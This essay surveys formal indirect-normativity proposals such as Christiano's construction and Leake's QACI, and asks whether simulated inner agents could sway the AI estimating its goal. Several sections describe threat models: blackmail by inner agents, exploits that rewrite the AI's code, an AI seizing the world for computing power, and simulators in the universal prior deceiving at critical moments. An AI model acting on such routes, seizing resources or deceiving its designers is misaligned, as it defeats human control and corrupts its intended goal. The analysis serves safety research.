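# Can agents simulated inside an AI's goal computation influence the AI that reasons about it?

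## What does it mean to give an AI a goal it cannot compute?

An AI that pursues a goal needs a statement of what counts as doing well, but nobody knows how to write one for most of what people care about. One response is indirect normativity, which an Effective Altruism Forum encyclopedia entry of the same name describes as the attempt to specify an AI's values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, rather than directly. Researchers who have tried to turn this into mathematics have defined a program, the *goal computation*, whose output would fix what the AI is to maximise. The program is exactly defined, but no physical computer could run it to the end. The *outer agent* is the AI in the real world that pursues this output, and it has to act on a guess about what the program would return.

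An example with no people in it shows how such guessing works. Let n be the number of primes below 2^(2^100). *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses n as an example of something easy to define and hard to compute. The number n has almost 4 × 10^29 digits. A short program could find n exactly by counting the primes one by one, but it would finish long after the last star had burned out. Suppose an agent must choose between $4.25 in cash and a contract that pays the last digit of n in dollars.

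The last digit already has a definite value. Suppose it is 3. Then 3 is the *true output*, which the goal computation would return if it were run to the end, and an agent that knew this would take the cash. But nobody knows a shortcut to the last digit, so a sensible agent treats the ten possibilities as equally likely, gets an average of 4.5 and signs the contract. The 4.5 is its *estimate*, its current expectation of the true output, formed with limited computing power. If the agent does more mathematics and proves that n is odd, the estimate rises to 5, so extra work can move a reasonable estimate further from the truth. If n had turned out to be even, the estimate would have dropped to 4 and the agent would have preferred the cash.

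The first twenty or so digits of n, however, take only a little work on a laptop to compute, using the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers. An agent with a contract on the first digit would have almost no uncertainty left. Features like these, which the outer agent can work out, make up the *tractable part* of a goal computation.

The agent's uncertainty about the last digit is *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not had the resources to derive. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's algorithm may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss they did not see, in which case only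 looking at the coin will help. Or they may know the input too but not have had time to work out the output, for example because the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They can reduce this second kind of uncertainty just by thinking.

Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a computation. If that digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, in the logician's sense that any statement implies a true one. A statement cannot have a lower probability than something that implies it. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, and its estimate would never differ from the true output. No real agent, and no AI that anyone could build, is a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

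With these pieces the outer agent's rule fits on a line. Write U for the true output, a for an action open to the outer agent, and t for the computation it has spent so far. The outer agent chooses

the action a that maximises E_t[U | a],

where E_t[U | a] is the value it expects U to have, by its lights at t, supposing that it does a. In the example U is the payment, E_t[U | contract] is 4.5 and E_t[U | cash] is 4.25.

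The rule gives the outer agent no reason to inflate its own estimate of U. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, illustrates this with two machines that hear a person call various actions "friendly". The first is rewarded for hearing the word, so it has a reason to trick the person into repeating it. The second treats the word as evidence about something hidden that it cares about, and tricking the person would only make that evidence less reliable. The outer agent is like the second machine because it cares about U and uses the estimate only as its best guide to U.

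### Uncomputable goals and expensive ones

A goal is computable if some program would finish and give the right answer, given enough time and memory, and uncomputable if no program would. Counting the primes below a given number is computable, and so is exactly simulating a person thinking for ten thousand years. The standard example of an uncomputable goal is deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gets every case right.

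Definitions that appeal to the simplest program that fits some data are closer to the designs described below. To confirm that it had found the shortest such program, a computer would have to determine which shorter candidates run forever and which are merely slow, and that is the halting problem again. The *universal prior*, a probability distribution over data that counts every program able to produce the data and gives shorter programs more weight, is uncomputable for the same reason. Garrabrant and colleagues treat its close relative, the universal semimeasure, as a formal model of good prediction, and note that it cannot be computed.

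Designers can usually make an uncomputable goal computable by capping the running time, so that only programs that finish within a set number of steps count. The capped goal still requires far too much computation to evaluate in practice. The argument about influence mostly concerns goals of this second kind, because everything inside their computation results from finitely many steps. The outer agent could in principle check any of it, might be able to run short stretches of it, and would eventually reach the true output if it kept going. With an uncomputable goal, no value of t guarantees reaching the true output. But at any realistic t, the outer agent is in much the same position in both cases, since it forms E_t[U | a] from the tractable part and acts on that estimate. Whatever can shift the estimate for a computable but intractable goal can presumably shift it for an uncomputable one.

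### A person with an unlimited computer

The goals that people have proposed to define in this way are about human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, suggested that an AI should aim at the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humanity. *Extrapolated volition* is what a person, or humanity, would want after idealised reflection with more knowledge and time. With such a goal, nobody has to settle ethics before building the AI, but someone still has to define "idealised reflection" precisely enough for a machine to use.

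In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed such a goal. To his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The construction begins with a large amount of high-resolution data about one real person's brain. H is defined as the simplest mathematical system that would match those data. Infinitely many systems match any finite recording, including one that stores the recording and produces gibberish afterwards. The simplicity requirement is meant to pick out the one that works like the brain. Nobody has to find H, because the definition only needs to single out one object, as "the number of primes below 2^(2^100)" singles out one number.

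T is an idealised computer with no limit on its speed or memory. We could define it using the textbook definition of a Turing machine with an input tape, or a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. The goal computation consists of H using T for as long as H likes.

A person in that position would probably put off moral philosophy at first. He might program himself pleasant surroundings, then make copies of himself, or emulations of other people, to argue with. He could then simulate whole societies and let them work on the question for what would feel to them like millennia. These people are the *deliberators*, whom the designers meant to include. They are among the *inner agents*, meaning all agents contained in the goal computation or in the outer agent's approximation of it. Some inner agents may not be deliberators, because T runs whatever program it receives and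 some programs contain agents that nobody intended.

Even in the idealised setting, a single program that never finishes would hang the terminal and leave U without a value. Cutting off any program that runs longer than, say, a million years would prevent this, but it would also rule out the enormous calculations that are the reason for including T.

At the end the process returns a single number, U. Although U takes no input, the outer agent can still maximise it, because the deliberators decide how to calculate it. They could write a program that contains a model of the real world, including the outer agent, and let U be the score they give to what happens there. The outer agent is itself a program, so its action is among the facts that determine U, and E_t[U | a] can be higher for one action than for another. It is harder to say exactly how to interpret the "| a". Arbital's *Indirect decision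 theory* defines the utility of a world as how good Christiano would judge it after idealised reflection. In it, he conceded that he had not said how to interpret the condition, and argued that people could delegate the understanding of decision theory to the AI as well.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that this precision is partly an illusion. The designers have to decide, for instance, whether the model of the person gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at analysis, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer from it may be part of what grounds human sympathy. The essay argues that every decision about what to include is a decision about what matters to ethical reasoning, and that the result could depend heavily on each one. This seems right, and it is a serious reason to doubt that the true output would be good. But whatever the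 designers choose, the result is still a definite U that the outer agent can't compute.

### A person who answers notes from himself

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) arrives at its deliberators in a different way. Leake works at Orthogonal, a small research organisation devoted to purely mathematical goals. In 2023 Leake explained the plan in a dialogue between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*, and Leake and Persson set out the formal version.

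Part of the scheme happens in the physical world, before the AI exists. Somebody generates a very large file of random data on a computer, and a chosen person reads it immediately. The person's policy is to spend about a week on any readable question in the file and then store a reply marked as the answer. In the actual world the file is noise, but the policy determines what the person would have done if it had contained a question.

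The rest of the goal is a mathematical formula. It sums over possible universes, treated as computations, and over the places in them where the random file occurs, giving more weight to simpler ways of locating it. Because the file is long and random, it should almost never occur anywhere except the intended place. Other data, such as a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code, help tie the formula to this world and this moment. (Minds elsewhere might forge such files to get their own answers read, a danger that Leake and Persson try to design against.) For each place, the formula uses pairs of programs that remove the file from a state of the world and insert a different one, leaving everything else unchanged. It then runs the altered world forward to the nearest marked answer. The result is a function that takes any question and returns the answers the person would have given if the file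 had contained that question.

The opening question is roughly "please return a good scoring of actions". A week is not long to decide what a superintelligence should do, so the person can reply with a formula that puts a new question, together with the week's notes, to the same person in the same week. That instance reads the notes, works for another week and writes to the next. The chain has no preset length and stops when an instance returns a formula that evaluates to a function giving every possible action a score between 0 and 1. The person can also arrange many instances in a branching network, so that if one gets hit by a truck (Leake's example), the others notice the missing answer and carry on.

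We can call that function S. The outer agent picks the action a that maximises the expected score E_t[S(a)], which is the earlier rule with U = S(a). The action is a direct input to S, whereas Christiano's number depends on the action through a world that the deliberators describe. In the version that Leake and Persson formalise, the outer agent acts only once. Leake imagines the action as a computer command, and expects a capable AI to use it to build and launch a better AI.

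Leake calls QACI an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition, though the volition starts out as one person's. Like Christiano's proposal, it is uncomputable as written, because the formal version ranges over all programs that always halt, and no algorithm can identify exactly those programs. Leake also stresses two protections: the week of answering lies in the AI's past, where the AI cannot pressure anyone, and the scoring program ignores all input, so nothing the AI does can change its true result.

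### Guessing without running

The natural objection to both designs is that no computer will ever be able to carry them out. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a forum post defending plans like QACI, replies that the goal only has to point at the right values. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI will form a good model of human values anyway, as part of its model of the world, and that if some intractable process would eventually arrive at those values, the AI will work out the result by a quicker route.

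Leake's dialogue gives a more everyday example, the question of whether Shinji, one of the characters, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Taken literally, the question requires simulating the universe from its beginning up to the present Shinji. But anyone in the room can answer it, and an AI that couldn't could ask them. Leake therefore keeps logical uncertainty out of the formula, so that the mathematics describes what is true and the AI forms beliefs about it. Orthogonal accordingly divides the work into finding a goal that would lead an unbounded mathematical oracle to take desirable actions and then, separately, designing a bounded AI that pursues that goal well enough to act satisfactorily.

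Christiano relied on a similar idea. People can already predict, without running anything, that his U would almost certainly be low for an action that involved torturing people. An AI that reasons as well as they do can predict this too, so it can behave tolerably long before it knows U in any detail.

These proposals assume that an agent can estimate the part of U that reflects human values without computing U in full, much as the prime number theorem gives the leading digits of a prime count. Mathematicians have proved how accurate that theorem is, but no theorem bounds the error of a guess about where ten thousand years of discussion would end, and people disagree about whether such guesses can be good enough to act on. The outer agent also may not settle for a rough guess. More computation could improve its estimate, and some early readers of Christiano's proposal worried that an AI might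 consume everything within reach to determine U more precisely.

The best-known formal account of this sort of reasoning is *logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on an analogy with a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a trader as a strategy for placing orders in response to each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit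 its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this condition, and that the prices of any logical inductor converge. If a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, the reasoner learns this in good time, often long before it could run the program. For late digits of π that it has no way to predict, it settles on about 10% for each possibility, as the agent with the contract did. However, these guarantees only cover the long run. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the theory sets no limit on how wrong it may be today about one particular goal computation. Its inventors call it "ultimately impractical" for managing logical uncertainty, and it does not choose what to think about.

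Unlike a count of primes, deliberators in a goal computation might respond to the fact that an agent is betting on the result. A person who finds himself at the keyboard of an unlimited computer has good reason to conclude that he is part of somebody's goal computation and that an outer agent is trying to predict him. Can inner agents influence the outer agent by choosing their actions with its reasoning in mind, even though no signal passes between them? If so, do the deliberators whom the designers meant to consult have that influence, or do any other agents that happen to exist in the goal computation or in the outer agent's approximation of it?

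## If the output is already fixed, what is left to influence?

Leake argues that the AI cannot hijack the true result of QACI's goal program, because the program is deterministic and ignores all input. The argument responds to a familiar failure, in which an AI that can ask a person what to do has a reason to manipulate the person, or the interface, into giving whatever answer makes its job easiest. Even if the person were in the past, out of the AI's reach, an AI that chose the questions could pick one that impaired the person's judgement, so in QACI the AI writes none of them.

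Leake's argument seems right about the function, whose output is already fixed. But the outer agent acts on its estimate of that output, and Leake's guarantee doesn't protect the estimate from influence.

Suppose the outer agent has to launch either a cautious successor or a fast one. If the goal computation ran to the end, the deliberators would give the cautious successor a score of 0.8 and the fast one 0.3. The outer agent can't run it, but has narrowed the result to two possibilities: either those scores, or 0.2 for the cautious successor and 0.9 for the fast one. If it is 70% confident in the first possibility, it expects 0.62 from the cautious successor and 0.48 from the fast one, so it launches the cautious one. If it is only 50% confident, it expects 0.5 and 0.6, so it launches the fast one. Anything that pushes its confidence below about 58% therefore changes which successor it launches,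 even though the true scores remain 0.8 and 0.3.

If the goal is computable, enough further computation would correct the mistake. However, Leake's AI halts after returning a single action, so the correction might come too late. An inner agent that wanted the fast successor would only need the estimate to be wrong when the AI chooses.

Current research also separates a fixed target from practical methods of estimation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, wants a mathematically well-defined function that says which behaviour to reward, even if the function is slow and impractical. It also wants estimators that can estimate a property of a computation's behaviour from a description of the computation, such as the weights of a neural network, without relying on samples of its inputs and outputs. An error in such an estimator would not change the target function, but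 it could change what a system trained with the estimator learned to do.

A deterministic program fixes the inner agents' behaviour along with its output, but they can still make choices that depend on their reasons, as people in a deterministic universe do. If a simulated woman decides to publish an argument, her decision is a step in the computation. An outer agent that works out this step may form a different estimate from the one it would have formed if she had decided to keep quiet. No signal passes from her to the outer agent. This is *acausal influence*, which means affecting another agent's choice only because it reasons about you. It is hard to say what "if she had decided to keep quiet" means when the program could not have run differently. The outer agent is a program too, so the "| a" in its own rule raises the same difficulty, and anyone who accepts that rule has already accepted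 some answer.

### Three ways for inner agents to matter

*Inner agents can determine the true output.* The designers want the deliberators to do this. The forum post *extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's proposal amounts to handing the extrapolation of values to a group of simulated humans, and favours idealising the human decision procedure directly, by that procedure's own criteria. "Outsourcing" is a fair description whether or not the alternative is feasible, because control over U passes from the designers to the deliberators.

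The wrong agents could also gain this influence. Someone might launch an unaligned superintelligence during the week of answering, and Leake lists protecting against this as an open problem. Such an AI might fill the future with forged answers that promote its own goals. Leake's formula is meant to exclude these by counting only the answers closest in time to the question. The formula might also pick out the wrong data by accident, but Leake hopes that such errors will be noise that the correct scoring functions outweigh. Deliberate forgeries are harder to handle, and Leake hopes that the person inside QACI will come up with a good enough decision theory to deal with them. All of these failures would change the function itself, so even an outer agent with unlimited computing power would perfectly maximise the wrong function.

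*Inner agents can shape the estimate without changing the true output.* Threats are a useful example because they can work in either way. Suppose an inner agent is in a position to make every score 0 unless the outer agent does what it wants. If it really would do so, the threat is part of the true output, and an outer agent that gives in is correctly maximising a goal that somebody has corrupted. If the inner agent is bluffing and the outer agent believes it, the true output is what it always was and only the estimate has moved. (How an inner agent could make a bluff convincing to someone it never meets is a separate problem.)

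*An argument against indirect normativity*, another forum post, appears to be about threats of roughly this kind. It never spells out its argument, which depends on "basilisks", the forum's name for ideas in which an agent can blackmail you merely because you can think about it. The forum banned discussion of basilisks at the time. According to the post, Christiano agreed that the argument was serious. One commenter was less worried about the goal definition, reasoning that the deliberators could notice any problem that people can notice now, and more worried that the AI evaluating the goal would have a bad decision theory, lose bargaining games and in effect abandon the evaluation. According to another reply, blackmail could let a distant attacker take over many kinds of AI, whether or not their goals were indirect.

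If the first reply is right, wise deliberators are only a partial defence, because their wisdom affects the outer agent's behaviour only to the extent that the outer agent works out what they would conclude. A threat that captures the outer agent early could stop it from working this out, even though the deliberators would have seen through the threat.

*Inner agents can exploit flaws in the machine that simulates them.* The outer agent may run short stretches of the goal computation, and a simulated program could use a bug in the software running it to write to memory outside the simulation. It could then edit the estimate or the outer agent's code. Leake worries about a similar attack one level up. The AI in QACI cares only about its mathematical problem and would take over the world to get more computing power if it could, so Leake wants to box it strongly against attacks through software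 and hardware. These are ordinary security problems. An exploit makes the machine depart from the simulated program's definition, and engineers can look for such faults and fix them. But inner agents can also shape the estimate without an exploit, because the outer agent can draw a mistaken conclusion from what it has computed even when every instruction executes correctly.

We can separate the three kinds of influence by imagining that the outer agent has a better computer. If the computer had no flaws, exploits would be impossible, but inner agents could still shape the estimate. If it could also run the goal computation to the end, the estimate would equal the true output, and only whoever determines that output would still have influence.

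### Could the AI steer the deliberators?

The outer agent might also influence the people simulated inside its goal computation. When readers discussed Christiano's proposal in 2012, one worried that the outer agent would use acausal control to make the simulated person output a definition that was easy to maximise, and came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general. Another answered that the outer agent does not control a program that does not respond to it, so the program should take no input and should not run the outer agent internally, which would be as unsafe as running any other unfriendly AI. Christiano replied that the deliberators would want to let the outer agent in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they control it. The discussion then turned to what "letting it in" meant. One view was that the outer agent should control the value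 of U, as any agent pursuing a goal tries to, but should not control the people who define U. The other was that this is a sensible precaution that the deliberators might later relax, for example to simulate part of the outer agent and see how it would behave under each definition they were considering. Some such simulation seems hard to avoid, since people who want to direct an AI's behaviour need some idea of how it will respond. Isolation restricts what the deliberators run and listen to, but it does not by itself stop the outer agent from drawing conclusions about them.

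### An agent with no outside world

A more general argument that some inner agents would have no interest in the outer agent at all comes from a proposal for getting useful designs out of an AI. People would simulate a small world with physics much like ours, containing an AI that tries to give the rest of that world some desired property. They would watch what it did and copy anything useful. The obvious worry is that the AI would manipulate the people watching into giving it more computing power.

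The AI and its small world form an abstract mathematical structure, which the spectators simulate only to find out what happens in it. The structure contains no spectators and no extra computers to seize. An AI in the structure would waste computation if it tried to manipulate spectators, because it would gain nothing it cared about, so it would drop the idea if it ever considered it. An accurate simulation does whatever the AI in the structure does, so it leaves the spectators alone too. The physical copy of the AI might be able to persuade the spectators to give it more computing power and then use that power to tamper with the simulation. But this would not change the abstract structure, and the AI's goal is only about that structure.

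This is compatible with an agent having preferences, as long as they concern only the structure. A critic of the proposal thought it sounded fatalistic and seemed incompatible with having preferences, but an AI that wants to build a bridge in the small world can plan and compete for resources there and still not care whether anyone is watching.

The same reasoning applies to a goal computation, which is also an abstract structure that an outer agent studies. A program simulated inside it that cares only about winning simulated chess tournaments would gain nothing from the outer agent's mistakes. Even if the outer agent set aside a thousand new computers for the program, none would appear in the tournament.

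The deliberators are different because the designers chose them for their concern about the outer world. Christiano's simulated person remembers living there and knows that people he loves may still be there. If he stopped caring about them, he would have little reason to spend ten thousand years working out a good U. So the argument about spectators applies to deliberators only if they lack the motive that is supposed to make them useful.

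Leake goes further and says that people in this position *should* try to steer the world outside. In the dialogue, one character asks what would happen if the person in QACI went mad on realising they existed only inside an AI's hypothesis. Another replies that the characters are fictional themselves. When asked why they don't try to escape, she explains that fictional characters can't, and should instead reason about who is writing them. She says their parent world is generally "realer" than theirs, so the coherent thing to do is to steer it, usually by cooperating with whatever it seems to be trying to do. Leake takes this as grounds for trusting the right sort of person with the job. That may well be right for a deliberator who shares the designers' aims, but the advice to cooperate depends on those aims. An inner agent that wanted something else from the outer world could accept every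 earlier step and try to steer the outer agent against the designers.

The argument about spectators also requires an accurate simulation. The outer agent doesn't have one of the whole goal computation, or it wouldn't need an estimate. It has to use shortcuts, such as running a few parts exactly and summarising the rest, or predicting how a debate would go from past debates among real people. The agents in these approximations may differ from those in the exact computation. For example, a predictor based on real human writing might represent people who care about the outer world even at points where the exact computation contains only programs indifferent to it.

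An approximation can also give the agents inside it a reason to compete for the outer agent's computing time. They don't need to compete for it in the abstract structure, where every step has a definite result whether or not anyone computes it. With an approximation, the outer agent decides which parts to examine closely and which to skip. If that decision depends on what the agents in the approximation do, they can affect how much of their own reasoning the outer agent follows.

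An inaccurate estimate would not by itself give the simulated agents influence. Most errors would presumably serve nobody's aims, like a misprint in a table of primes. The errors would favour someone's aims only if the approximation represented agents that want something from the outer agent, in enough detail for their plans to affect the estimate.

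## Who could the inner agents be, and what would they want?

The deliberators are the obvious candidates, and if everything works as intended, they control all of the true output. Unintended agents can also appear. A deliberator might create them, the definition of the deliberator might specify the wrong mind, or the outer agent might produce them when it takes shortcuts.

The deliberators should want what the designers want, but they could come to want something else without malice. When Christiano presented his proposal in the forum post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), one reader suggested that if egoism turned out to be the right morality, or if human values had a large selfish part, the simulated people would eventually realise this and get the AI to value them instead of the biological humans outside. Another reader noted that even counting everyone equally could have this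 result, because the simulated people might vastly outnumber the biological ones.

A selfish deliberator would try to influence the outer agent, though, only if he thought it mattered to him whether a physical computer runs his part of the computation. If he thinks his life is just as real when no computer runs it, the outer agent has nothing to offer him.

### Deliberators who change

Ten thousand years of reflection would change anyone, and that is partly its purpose. The danger is a change that the original person would have rejected. One reader imagined kidnapping someone, putting him in a box and telling him to spend the rest of his life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure another person's cancer. After ten years, the captive might be mentally ill and might give the wrong answer out of spite.

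Christiano expected his deliberator to program pleasant surroundings, which might prevent this but would also bring temptations. The person might simulate an attractive companion, things might get worse from there, and he could put off the actual problem for ever. Small early choices about his surroundings would also affect later ones, so the process could be chaotic. Christiano also described a kind of drift that seems harder to avoid. Once the person realises that he is in a hypothetical situation, he may change his views about how much people in hypothetical situations matter morally.

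Deliberators who have drifted from the person's original aims control the true output as much as faithful ones would, because the definition uses whatever the process returns without comparing it with those aims. Drifted deliberators could want almost anything. A resentful one might want the outer world to go badly, while one who has retreated into private pleasures might want nothing from it.

QACI limits drift within a single mind because no instance works for longer than a week, but drift could still build up in the notes. If an instance answers with a formula for a much longer simulation, the people in that simulation can drift like the people in Christiano's.

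### Agents that the deliberators create

Besides making copies and emulations, Christiano's deliberator might find colleagues by simulating worlds like Earth and reconstructing people from them. The simulations would include everyone who ever lives in those worlds, with whatever aims their history has given them. One reader doubted that a moral person would run them, since some of the worlds would be hellish. The inhabitants have no control over the true output until a deliberator starts to listen to them or gives them some power.

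AIs are a more serious case. Building a superintelligence on a real computer takes ingenuity, but with T a person could try every program up to a million bits long and keep whichever does best on some test. The winner might be an agent that does well because it wants to be picked. Several of Christiano's readers already thought that people inside the computation would need safeguards against creating an unfriendly AI. Such an AI would have whatever goals the selection process happened to produce, and if it took over the deliberation, it would control the whole true output from then on.

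In QACI the AI could also come from outside the deliberator's office, because the formula reruns the whole world, including everyone else's computers. The risk Leake raises, that someone launches an AI during the week of answering, grows with the length of the chain. If each rerun has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a launch, and the reruns differ enough for the risks to be independent, a chain of 10,000 instances has about a 63% chance of at least one launch. An AI that corrupted a single answer could write the notes that all later instances rely on.

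### How a search for one person can find someone else

Both designs specify their deliberator only by a description, and something else might fit that description better. H, for example, is the simplest system that matches a recording of a brain, and that system might not be a model of the brain.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) considers programs that predict what a particular human will type next. (The Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior.) One program simulates the human and their immediate surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the universe from the beginning of time and then looks up what the human types. The third takes far longer to run, but it may be shorter to write down, because the initial conditions of a universe can be much simpler than the present state of a brain. However, it must also include instructions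 for finding the right keyboard, and these could be long.

A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and copies the answer from their simulation. The shortest program is often this roundabout. Xu illustrates this with an invented programming language, python^10, in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks. Ordinary Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. So the shortest way to write almost any program in python^10 is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and then put normal Python in quotation marks. If the designers of python^10 had added some security feature that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

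If a program of the fourth kind were the simplest match for the brain recording, H would contain a universe full of strangers who had reproduced the recording exactly. Once the definition connected them to T, they could type whatever they liked.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, described several of these problems four months before he published his own formal goal. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a human's behaviour may consist mostly of that description, and so hardly isolate the human. Second, simulators with far greater resources than the people they simulate could change the environment of an experiment and so control its result without the experimenters noticing. Third, some agents may follow timeless decision theory, choosing as if they were settling the output of every computation that reproduces their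 reasoning. Such an agent might realise that somebody was trying to specify its behaviour, and shape that behaviour accordingly. Changing the measure of simplicity might solve individual problems, but Christiano saw no ready general solution.

The third hazard can make even a correct match a source of influence, because the agent who shapes the result may be the person the designers wanted. Simulators, by contrast, only need to imitate that person for as long as the recording lasts. A commenter on Christiano's later work called such an imitation a "muman", which passes for a human while an AI is learning human values but has the values of its simulator.

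QACI searches for a file instead of a brain. Leake calls an accidental wrong match a naive mislocation and a forged one an adversarial mislocation. Inserting a new question at a naive mislocation produces garbage, which benefits an agent only by luck. A forger, such as a remote alien or the AI itself, would try to make its fakes as easy as possible to locate so that they attract the most weight in the formula.

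Leake wants to exclude the AI's own forgeries by having the formula find the first instance of the AI and count only questions and answers that came before it. This seems sound if the formula finds the right AI. It protects less against aliens, who could forge both an AI and a file, although they would need to know a lot about Earth to match the other data in the formula. The forgers' share of the formula's true output would equal their share of the total weight.

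### Do hostile agents dominate the universal prior?

Christiano later made a much stronger claim about strangers in simple universes. He argued that they probably control the largest part of the universal prior whenever someone uses it to make an important decision. His argument, which Xu fills out with estimates, has five premises:

1. Every extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the universal prior, and running time costs nothing.
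2. Some very short programs contain universes in which intelligent life evolves and spreads. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. In the most favourable programming language he allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at long intervals. He rounds the total up to 16 bytes and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable.
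3. Some of the inhabitants would want to influence the prior. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their behaviour affects the prior's predictions, and so affects anyone elsewhere who relies on those predictions.
4. They could predict well where it matters. They would look for worlds in which someone makes important decisions with a version of the prior that favours their own universe, and they would ignore all other worlds. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on these is worth a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.
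5. After a long run of correct predictions, they would give a false one at a critical moment. This adds nothing to the program's length, because the inhabitants think of the strategy themselves.

The second premise rests on guesses, because nobody has shown that a pattern in an 8-by-8 square can lead to intelligent life. But the conclusion only requires the hostile program to be shorter than the honest programs that fit the same data, not to be tiny.

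Suppose the data come from a camera on Earth, and an honest program and a hostile one both fit everything recorded so far. Suppose also that their universes take the same number of bits to describe. The honest program then needs instructions for finding the camera and reading its data, say 1,000 bits. The hostile program needs 600 bits of instructions to read the highest-energy events in its universe. An advanced civilisation can arrange those events to spell out a message. Christiano chose both figures arbitrarily.

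We also have to count the bits needed to specify what the hostile program's inhabitants do. If one civilisation in a thousand tries this, that adds 10 bits. If it spreads its efforts evenly over 2^60 important streams of data, specifying that it imitates our camera adds another 60. The total is 670 bits, or 330 fewer than the honest program. Each bit saved doubles a program's weight in the prior, so the hostile program gets 2^330, or about 10^99, times the weight of the honest one. But if finding the camera takes only 650 bits, the honest program is 20 bits shorter and gets about a million times the weight of the hostile one. The argument depends almost entirely on numbers like these, which nobody knows.

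A critic who went through Christiano's argument line by line denied that such programs form the bulk of the prior. The inhabitants live in the machine's working memory, and the machine writes its predictions on a separate tape that it never reads, so they cannot observe which events in their world produce output. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally short program writes a 0. Even if they knew everything about a small machine with ten internal states except its output rules, they would face 3^80 equally likely possibilities. And if they believed that they existed only because their predictions had come true so far, they would expect a deliberately false prediction to end their existence.

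Christiano replied that the inhabitants only need to cover more of the possible rules than the camera does, so they don't need to know which rule is correct. A camera is an arbitrary object whose builders gave no thought to the machine their universe runs on, whereas a civilisation could write its message in star-sized clumps of matter, vast numbers of cameras and many other places at once. The uncertainty about 0 and 1 also halves the weight of the honest program, so it doesn't affect the comparison. No one would switch these civilisations off for a mistake, because the user of the prior only reasons about them and doesn't run them.

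The critic's remaining objection was that a short program could pick out important streams of data directly, without a civilisation. He put such a program at about 30 bits. For the route through a civilisation he added 18 bits for its emergence, 18 for the machine not having produced any output yet, 40 for good guesses about the output rule, 15 for the decision to imitate important data and 5 for the decision to deceive, which makes 96. On those figures the direct program has 2^66 times the weight. Christiano answered that if a program can search many worlds for important data, a simpler one can probably search them for signals that a civilisation left there to be found. The critic agreed that this would save a good deal, and guessed that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Christiano's main remaining doubt was whether any advanced civilisation would want to do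 this. (The forum post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem, that the inhabitants cannot compute the prior they are attacking.)

Cole Wyeth had also rejected the argument, because he considered the universal prior a sound way to reason. If a good reasoner takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, then we should too, and its doing so is not the result of an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he partly gave this up. The universal prior gives no special weight to the hypothesis that it is running on a computer inside the universe it predicts. Before any data comes in, the inside of a star is as likely a source of its observations as a robot's camera. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to pick out a decision-maker. The hostile program avoids most of these bits, because simulators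 who want influence only simulate decision-makers. The argument then depends on whether the simulators' physics takes more bits to describe than the location of our planet.

Wyeth doubts that the simulators win by much, if they win at all. Their universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and contain a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants have to care a lot about what happens in other mathematical universes. The simulators also become less probable over time, because they would intervene at pivotal moments, and every such moment that passes normally is evidence against them. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. That seems reasonable, but none of these arguments shows that the honest program is the shortest, which a designer needs to be true if they define a person as the simplest fit to some data.

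### Can an AI filter out impostors?

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA proposal explicitly tries to deal with impostors. The AI searches its hypotheses about the world for the agents that brought the AI into existence, works out which of them is its user, and infers the user's goals from the user's behaviour. People don't state their preferences through a channel, so there is none for the AI to tamper with. But if a hypothesis says that simulators are responsible for everything the AI sees, the AI could mistake the simulators for its user. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack.

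In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (2022), Martín Soto doubts that PreDCA can remove the attackers, though he calls it probably the most serious attempt to make something like coherent extrapolated volition viable. Kosoy had considered using a model from cognitive science to recognise humans. Soto objects that the model would have to be very precise, because the attackers can resemble humans as closely as the details of the AI's search for hypotheses allow. He adds that the model could test only what a mind computes, not what it is physically made of.

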